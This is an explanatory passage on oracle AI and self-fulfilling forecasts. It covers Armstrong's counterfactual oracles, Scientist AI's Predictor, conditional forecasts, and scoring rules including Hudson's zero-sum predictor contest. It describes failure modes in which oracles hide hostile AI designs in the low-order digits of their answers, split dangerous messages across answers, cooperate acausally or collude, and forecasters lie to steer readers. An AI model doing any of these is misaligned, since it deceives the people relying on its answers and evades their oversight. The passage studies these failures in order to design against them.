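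Several short answers can add up to a long one. If designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, they might split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles, each giving 5 bits of the answer. The two halves could be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Each oracle should also be designed to maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

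### When other oracles are answering too

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't help if the council gets the same information from another. Suppose that after an erasure the council asks a second oracle, which also has a 1% chance of erasure and would answer "30%". The council then nearly always puts up the barrier, so the first oracle's best answer is the risk after its own erasure, 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.3, or about 5.3%. If the council reads that answer, it does nothing, and the risk is 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Asking again next week would cause the same problem if there was still time to put up the barrier.

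This rule is hard to enforce on oracles that belong to other people. If each of three oracles has its answer erased independently 1% of the time, all three answers are erased together only once in a million. The owners could bring that rate back to 1% by using one shared random draw to decide when to erase, but they would all have to agree to it.

Even an oracle with no rivals can face this problem if it assumes that it doesn't exist. It may predict that people with such an important question would build another oracle and read that one's answer. Assuming that nobody reads any oracle's answer avoids this, but the assumed world is even less like the real one.

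#### Linked answers

Armstrong conceded in a later post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, that both oracle designs can fail if oracles cooperate. This can happen with just two counterfactual oracles. Each oracle hides in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would give the *other* oracle the highest possible reward. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer while people read the second's and build the AI it describes, the first oracle receives that reward. The oracles could put the designs in the least significant digits of their answers, with little loss of accuracy.

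In this example with invented numbers, the oracles face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Suppose an honest answer gets an average reward of 0.58 when erased, hiding a design lowers the reward by 0.001, the hostile AI gives a reward of 1, and each oracle's answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased. The table gives an oracle's expected reward when its own answer has been erased.

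| | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle hides a design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives an honest answer | 0.580 | 0.996 |
| Hides a design | 0.579 | 0.995 |

Under CDT, an oracle answers honestly, because that earns 0.001 more whatever the other oracle does. Under EDT, it also treats its choice as evidence of what the other will do. If the two are built alike, hiding a design is evidence that the other will hide one too. EDT then favors hiding a design once doing so raises the probability that the other hides one by about a quarter of a percentage point. The oracles don't need to communicate. Armstrong adds that whether oracles that reason this way will try to hide designs depends on their incentives and on people's precautions.

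Building an oracle that follows CDT may not be enough, because other people's oracles may not follow it. One of those oracles could commit to hiding a design for an AI that would reward the first oracle only if the first oracle had also hidden one. Once the first oracle works out that the other has made this commitment, CDT recommends that it hide a design too.

Armstrong's remedy is an oracle that reasons in two stages. It first assumes that it and anything that reasons the same way will give a harmless default answer, and works out what other oracles would do in that case. A partner that expects the default answer gains nothing by hiding a design, so it answers honestly. The oracle then chooses its best answer as if that choice had no bearing on what its partner does.

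He acknowledges that such an oracle has false beliefs about the world, since others may predict its actual behavior and not the default. It would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would have reason to design a successor that reasoned differently, so its developers would have to make sure the feature was preserved. The oracle would also have to recognize when a partner was only pretending that it would hide a design whatever happens. The remedy doesn't make low-bandwidth oracles safe if they answer in turn. The first can begin a dangerous message knowing that the next will see it and gain by finishing it, which even CDT recommends.

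A comment on *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a failure that requires no cooperation. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. In the crop oracle's simulation, people build a hostile AI from a design encoded in the share oracle's numbers, and the AI then controls the harvest. The crop oracle therefore predicts yields that encode the same AI. The share oracle's simulation works the same way, so each prediction is accurate given the other. The two oracles could reach this fixed point even though nothing selected it for its reward.

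The commenter suggests that each oracle should suppose that its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever anyone runs or simulates it. The other oracle would then be alone in the simulated world, and a single counterfactual oracle should be safe. This requires a way to recognise the same algorithm in different hardware or inside another system's simulation, which the commenter grants may be hard to define. It also isn't clear that the proposal would work for two oracles of different types.

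### From unread answers to published ones

The Predictor and Scaffold described earlier belong to Scientist AI, a research programme that aims to build a system that estimates probabilities without having goals. Its early proposals were close to Armstrong's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens the programme's design to his oracles and suggests asking questions on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it. The paper also calls for guardrails against questions with inconsistent conditions, because such questions may have more than one acceptable answer and so leave the system a choice. "What will the council do, given that nobody has ever read your answers?" could be such a question if the system's data show that the council has read them for years.

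By March 2026 the question had changed to how likely an event would be *if* the system gave the answer q, for various values of q. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who ask it in *The Scientist AI*, still call it counterfactual. For the flood, the estimate is 5% if q is 30%, and 30% if q is 5%. The system doesn't choose q, so it can't use q to steer the outcome. When several values of q would prove correct if given, *The Scientist AI* suggests choosing among them in a way that ignores the consequences, such as taking the answer that commits to the least about the future.

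Bengio and colleagues made this a formal requirement in July 2026. Their Predictor treats a published answer as an intervention. Supposing that the Scaffold publishes "30%" can therefore raise the probability it gives to a barrier being built, but must not raise the probability it gives to more snow having fallen in the mountains last winter. This deals with Heitzig's objection, because the Predictor's answer is now a prediction about the world in which people have read it.

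Their design still uses the case where nobody reads the answer as the baseline for the Scaffold's safety check. In the flood example, the check would show that publishing "30%" lowers the risk by 25 points.

The newer design has more to estimate. A counterfactual oracle only has to estimate what happens when nobody reads its answer, and every erasure provides an example. If forecasts are whole percentages, the Predictor has to estimate the outcome for each of 101 possible announcements and for silence, although the Scaffold will publish at most one announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure such estimates are accurate is still an open problem.

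## Asking for one forecast for each possible action

A council deciding whether to put up a flood barrier could ask for both the risk of a flood with the barrier and the risk without it, which are 5% and 30% in the earlier example. Both numbers stay correct whatever the council decides after reading them. The resident who needed the 5% figure can use the same forecast by checking whether the barrier is up.

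A set of forecasts like this, one for each action the reader might take, is called a *conditional forecast*. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the UN climate panel, which projects global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. A conditional forecast can also take much less work than a table of reactions to every possible announcement. The flood Predictor had to estimate the risk for 101 announcements, but if an announcement affects the risk only by changing what the council does, two estimates are enough, one for each action.

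### When the action is the only route

Write F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the problem *forecast-invariant* if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where do(F) marks an intervention that sets the announcement. In words, once we know what the reader did, the announcement makes no further difference to the outcome. There is then exactly one correct forecast for each action.

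They show when this holds using a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The action A has to *separate* the forecast F from the outcome Y, meaning that knowing A blocks every connection between F and Y. Separation fails if the forecast affects the outcome by a route that avoids the action. It can also fail if something the forecaster left out influences both the action and the outcome.

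In an invented example of such a hidden influence, half of a surgeon's patients are severely ill, and she can see which ones. The operation's survival rate is 50% for the severely ill and 90% for the others. If she reads a forecast that 70% of patients survive the operation, she operates on everyone, and 70% survive. If the forecast she reads is 50%, she operates only on the severely ill, and 50% survive. Either forecast comes true, even though it affects patients only through her decision. The forecaster can fix this by giving separate figures for the two kinds of patient, or by forecasting what would happen if the surgeon operated regardless of what she saw.

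Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only the diagram, separation is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee a correct forecast. To see why it is necessary, suppose that some route from the forecast to the outcome avoids the action. The public could then react so that the event never happens if the forecast gives it a 100% chance under at least one action, and always happens otherwise. Every possible forecast would be wrong, because it would either give a 100% chance to an event that never happens or give a lower chance to an event that always happens. Few real publics would react this way, so a correct conditional forecast may exist without separation, but knowing the diagram isn't enough to guarantee one.

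In the Covid-19 example, where no single number was correct, the conditional forecast is that a wave will certainly come without social distancing and certainly won't come with it. Policy makers who read this impose distancing, and no wave comes. The forecast is correct for both actions, although the outcome tests only the figure for distancing.

A forecaster who learns from data may need to correct a single forecast many times, but with a separate forecast for each action, one retraining is enough, provided that readers sometimes take every action. The forecaster can then learn the right figure for each action from the outcomes that followed any earlier forecast.

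### Forecasts that act by another route

Suppose a finance ministry asks a newspaper for the chance of a run on a bank if the ministry guarantees deposits, and the chance if it doesn't. Depositors also read these forecasts. If deposits are guaranteed, they ignore the forecast, and the chance of a run is 2%. If not, they react to the forecast for that case, p, as they did at the first bank, so the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.8p. That forecast is correct only if p is the fixed point, 25%. If these depositors reacted along the curve with three fixed points, the newspaper would again have to choose among three correct forecasts.

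The same thing happens when a coach asks for the team's chance of winning with each of two goalkeepers, and the goalkeepers lose or gain confidence after seeing the answer. A company that publishes forecasts for each of its possible plans may also help a rival prepare for them. Showing the forecast only to the person who will act prevents both effects, but that isn't possible for a forecast meant for the public. Boeken and colleagues mention that Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland instead predicted only over periods too short for new policies to make much difference.

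Vague descriptions of the actions cause a milder version of the problem. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. A forecast that she won't enjoy a restaurant may lead her to order something cheap there, which helps the forecast come true. If she asks about each dish instead, each forecast can influence the result less, but she has to request many more forecasts.

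### The forecast that nobody checks

Even with separation, a forecaster may have a reason to lie. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action C with probability 0.05, and the reader takes whichever has the higher forecast. The forecaster receives the quadratic score on her forecast for that action.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for C | Reader takes | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
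| 60% (honest) | 5% (honest) | A | 0.52 |
| 0% | 5% (honest) | C | 0.905 |

She does better by calling A hopeless, because people then choose C, which nearly always fails and is therefore easy to predict. Nobody tries A, so nobody discovers the lie. An auditor who looked only at the actions people took would find that she forecast a 5% success rate and that about 5% succeeded.

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is correct, and the forecast with the highest expected score is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the care. Conditional forecasts can be correct, but the forecaster still has an incentive to make the unit withhold care. If she is honest, the unit gives the care, her 20% forecast is scored,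 and she can expect a quadratic score of 0.68. If she says the risk is 90% without the care and 95% with it, the unit withholds the care and she can expect 0.82.

### Scores that rise with success

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a reader who takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule gives the forecaster the right incentives. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so it pays an honest forecaster as much for an action that succeeds 5% of the time as for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The forecaster therefore has no reason to share the reader's preference for the 95% action.

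They also characterised the smooth rules that do work. A simple one pays 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast. If the true probability is q, the expected payment is 2pq − p², which reaches its maximum, q², when p = q. An honest forecaster can then expect 0.36 from A, while steering the reader to C would earn her at most 0.0025 on average. Her expected payment rises with the chosen action's chance of success, so she now wants the reader to take the better action.

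Such a rule is enough for one forecaster but not for a market. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes decision markets as ways to choose an action based on forecasts of the consequences. In one common design, traders take turns changing the forecasts, and each receives the score of her new forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. She is paid only for forecasts about the action the reader takes.

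Othman and Sandholm proved that a trader in such a market can always benefit from exaggerating. Suppose the market's forecast is 60% for A, which is correct, and 70% for C, whose true chance is 5%. If the last trader corrects C to 5%, the reader takes A and she earns nothing. If she lowers C only to 61%, the reader takes C and she can expect to earn 0.22 under the quadratic score, and still 0.11 under the asymmetric rule. She profits from improving C's forecast only if the reader takes C, so she keeps that forecast above A's.

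### Taking every action some of the time

The reader could make every forecast matter by sometimes choosing at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* how to do this for markets as well as single forecasters. The reader gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance she gave the action she takes.

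Suppose the reader takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. The weighting multiplies a score on the rarely taken action by 100, which exactly offsets its rarity. The forecaster's expected payment is therefore the sum of her expected scores on both actions, whichever one she makes look better. She expects 0.52 + 0.905 = 1.425 if she reports honestly and −0.2 + 0.905 = 0.705 if she calls A hopeless.

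Random choice is much less effective without the weighting. In this example, a forecaster who receives the plain quadratic score still gains by lying unless the reader takes the worse-looking action about a third of the time.

Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action whenever a random draw selects it. If the intensive care unit withheld extra care from a random 1% of 10,000 patients of the type described above, about 70 more would die. A reader also may not know her exact probabilities, and a system trained this way would need enormous amounts of data if some of those probabilities were tiny. The forecaster's payments would also vary widely, since they are a hundred times as large whenever the 1% action is drawn.

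In 2014 the same group proposed a method that doesn't require random choice, in which the reader asks a single expert to recommend an action.

### Paying the adviser what the reader gains

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this approach in *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020). In the simplest version, the adviser's score is the utility the reader ends up with. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the adviser can expect a score of 0.6 from action A and 0.05 from C, so she wants the reader to take A. But this score gives her no reason to report the right probability, because her expected score would be the same if she said that A had a 90% chance of success.

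The rule that pays 2p − p² or −p² also rewards the right number, but only because there are two outcomes. Suppose a treatment can leave a patient dead, disabled or healthy, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. One treatment certainly leaves him disabled, and another gives him an even chance of death or full health. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so the rule must pay an honest adviser equally for either. If it paid more for one, she would still recommend it when the other became slightly better. The rule must also pay the same for a third treatment with probabilities halfway between those of the first two. But a strictly proper rule always pays less for such a blend than it pays on average for the two distributions. So no rule can both make the adviser recommend the best treatment in every case and strictly reward the full list of probabilities.

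Boeken and colleagues get around this by assuming a minimum gap between the actions. If the reader knows that any two actions differ in expected utility by more than Δ, she can pay

utility + Δ × accuracy score

with both utility and the accuracy score scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The accuracy part is too small to make a worse action attractive. In the example the gap is 0.55, so the reader could set Δ to 0.5 and rescale the quadratic score. Honesty then earns the adviser 0.98, and steering the reader to C earns 0.526. Overstating A's chances by ten points costs her 0.005. Boeken and colleagues think such a gap might be a reasonable assumption for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. If the actions might be almost equally good, Δ has to be tiny, and so does the reward for accuracy.

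All these payments require the reader to put a number on how well things went, which Hudson considers difficult in general. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what the reader wants or her ability to report it. For example, an adviser paid according to the reader's reported satisfaction would gain from an action that made her report satisfaction whatever happened.

### Readers who respond in other ways

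So far the reader has taken the action that looked best, apart from deliberate random choices. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the reader may respond to the forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee a correct forecast, even for the action she takes. In their example, the first action succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The reader takes the second only if its forecast is at least 40% and the forecast for the first is at most 40%.

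If the forecaster is honest, the reader takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.50. If she reports 40% for both actions, the reader takes the second, and her expected score rises to 0.58. This time even the forecast that gets tested is too high, by 15 points. If the reader instead chooses at random a third of the time and follows the usual rule otherwise, lying still has the higher expected score, at 0.56 compared with 0.52 for honesty.

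Their second remedy is to stop charging the forecaster for events being hard to predict. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the average squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures her mistake and the second the event's unpredictability. She can lower the second term by steering the reader towards predictable actions, so Boeken and colleagues charge her only for the first. The reader doesn't know q but can estimate the charge by using the same forecast on several similar occasions. If she takes an action n times and it succeeds with frequency r, the charge per occasion is

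(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the observed frequency, so the charge is right on average whenever n is at least 2.

This method also works for a single forecast without separation, as long as some correct forecast exists. The forecaster's expected charge is zero if her announcement is a fixed point and positive otherwise. But the method doesn't choose among fixed points, and it doesn't penalize lies about actions that nobody takes. A forecaster who falsely calls A hopeless and is right about C has an expected charge of zero, the same as an honest one. If the reader occasionally tries A, the lie raises her expected charge and gains her nothing, so honesty is strictly better without any weighting.

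### Two predictors in a zero-sum contest

Hudson cancels the reward for predictability without estimating it. Two predictors make forecasts for every action, and once the reader has acted, each receives her own score minus the other's:

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

Here p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken, q is the true distribution of that action's outcomes, and s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. With more than two predictors, each receives her own score minus the average of the others' scores. If the reader takes a more predictable action, all the scores rise equally, so the differences between them don't change.

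The reader also needs a way to handle disagreements. In Hudson's main version, she judges each action by whichever forecast makes it look best, and takes the action that then looks best overall. With actions A and C and the quadratic score, the results are:

| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Reader takes | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Says 0% for A | Honest | A | −0.72 | +0.72 |
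| Says 0% for A | Says 0% for A | C | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row can't last, because either predictor could gain 0.72 by telling the truth about A. Exaggerated forecasts can't last either. If both predictors said that C had a 90% chance of success, one could switch to the true 5%. The reader would still take C because of the other's 90% forecast, and the honest predictor would expect to gain 1.445.

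Hudson's theorem covers two or more predictors. It assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action, and that their forecasts form a Nash equilibrium. In every such equilibrium, the reader takes the action she would choose if she knew those probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. The reader must be able to rank the forecasts, but doesn't need to put a number on the result. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this form can have this property, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

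#### Forecasts for the actions not taken

The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the other actions, but the contest limits some lies about them. Suppose another action, B, has a 50% chance of success, and predictor 2 says 30%. Predictor 1 can claim a little over 60% for B, so that the reader takes B instead of A. She wins because her forecast is about 10 points off and predictor 2's is 20 points off. In equilibrium, forecasts for B are therefore between 40% and 60%. The contest allows much larger lies about C. Predictor 1 would have to exaggerate C by 55 points to get the reader to take it, so predictor 2 could safely say anything from 0% to 60%.

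A reader who wants honest forecasts for more actions can choose partly at random. Under Hudson's conditions, she gets an honest forecast for every action that has some chance of being chosen, and she can leave out any action she wouldn't risk if she knew the truth. So the intensive care unit would not have to withhold care from anyone. Honesty also becomes strictly best for every action if the reader always takes an action on which the predictors disagree, whenever there is one. But even tiny errors would then make her choose an action without regard to what she wants.

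She may also be reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecasts, and could average them all instead. Averaging works with two predictors if her preferences satisfy a standard condition called independence, which holds for anyone who maximises expected utility. With many predictors, it can fail. Suppose thirty predictors all say 0% for A and 5% for C. If one of them switched to 100% for A and 0% for C, the average would rise to only 3.3% for A and fall to only 4.8% for C. She would still choose C, so no predictor could gain by being the only one to favour A. Hudson's preprint (2024) proves that this failure disappears if groups of predictors can change their forecasts together.

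The contest also helps when the diner has too many dishes to ask about each one. She can split the dishes in half, ask the predictors how much she would enjoy her eventual choice from each half, keep the better half, and repeat until one dish is left. With a million dishes, this takes twenty rounds. Hudson proves that the predictors stay honest even though each answer affects later questions.

#### The experiments

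Hudson tested the contest in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The reader had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to take actions with higher forecast utility. Hudson kept the reward for influence when training the predictors, so that they could learn to steer the reader.

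He compared ordinary training with two versions of the contest. In one, a predictor competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the predictor made two forecasts that competed against each other, and these differed slightly because the training switched off random parts of the network each time.

The predictors with ordinary training became the most accurate about the actions the reader took, because they steered the reader towards predictable ones. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the reader's utility stopped improving. Hudson explains that the worse a forecast for an action was, the more the predictor gained by keeping the reader away from that action, so the forecast never got corrected. In both versions of the contest, by contrast, accuracy and the reader's utility kept rising.

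In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer. The contest against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence, as one would expect, since the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. The version with two different forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that when the two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one gains if the reader takes that action.

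Hudson got similar results with the Brier score, with more than two predictors, with averaged forecasts, and after initial training on historical data. But the reader in the main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so these experiments don't directly test the theorem about a reader who always takes the best action. Only the version with differing forecasts did better than removing the reward for influence. The networks adjusted step by step and didn't plan, whereas the contest is meant to work even for predictors that deliberately look for the highest score.

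#### Different knowledge and collusion

If one predictor knows more than the other, she can again gain by steering the reader toward the action about which her rival is most mistaken. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 20% of the time. Predictor 1 knows this, but predictor 2 believes and reports 50% for A and 55% for B. If predictor 1 is honest, the reader takes A and predictor 1 wins by only 0.02. If she lowers her forecast for A to 50%, the reader takes B because of predictor 2's 55% forecast, and predictor 1 wins by 0.245.

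A simpler way to use two predictors doesn't require them to know the same things. One recommends an action and is paid in proportion to the reader's resulting utility. The other sees the recommendation, forecasts what will happen if the reader follows it, and receives an ordinary proper score. If the reader is committed to following the recommendation, the second predictor can't influence the choice of action. But the reader again has to assign a numerical value to the result, which the contest doesn't require.

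Two copies of one system would have the same knowledge, but might find it easier to collude. If both call A hopeless, each scores zero, just as if both were honest, so they could agree to do this for the sake of some outside goal. The only thing in the contest that discourages collusion is that each copy could gain 0.72 by breaking the agreement. As with the oracles that could hide designs in their answers, copies that follow CDT would not cooperate. Under EDT, a copy that is certain the other's forecast will match its own expects a score of zero whatever it forecasts, so it has no reason to be accurate.
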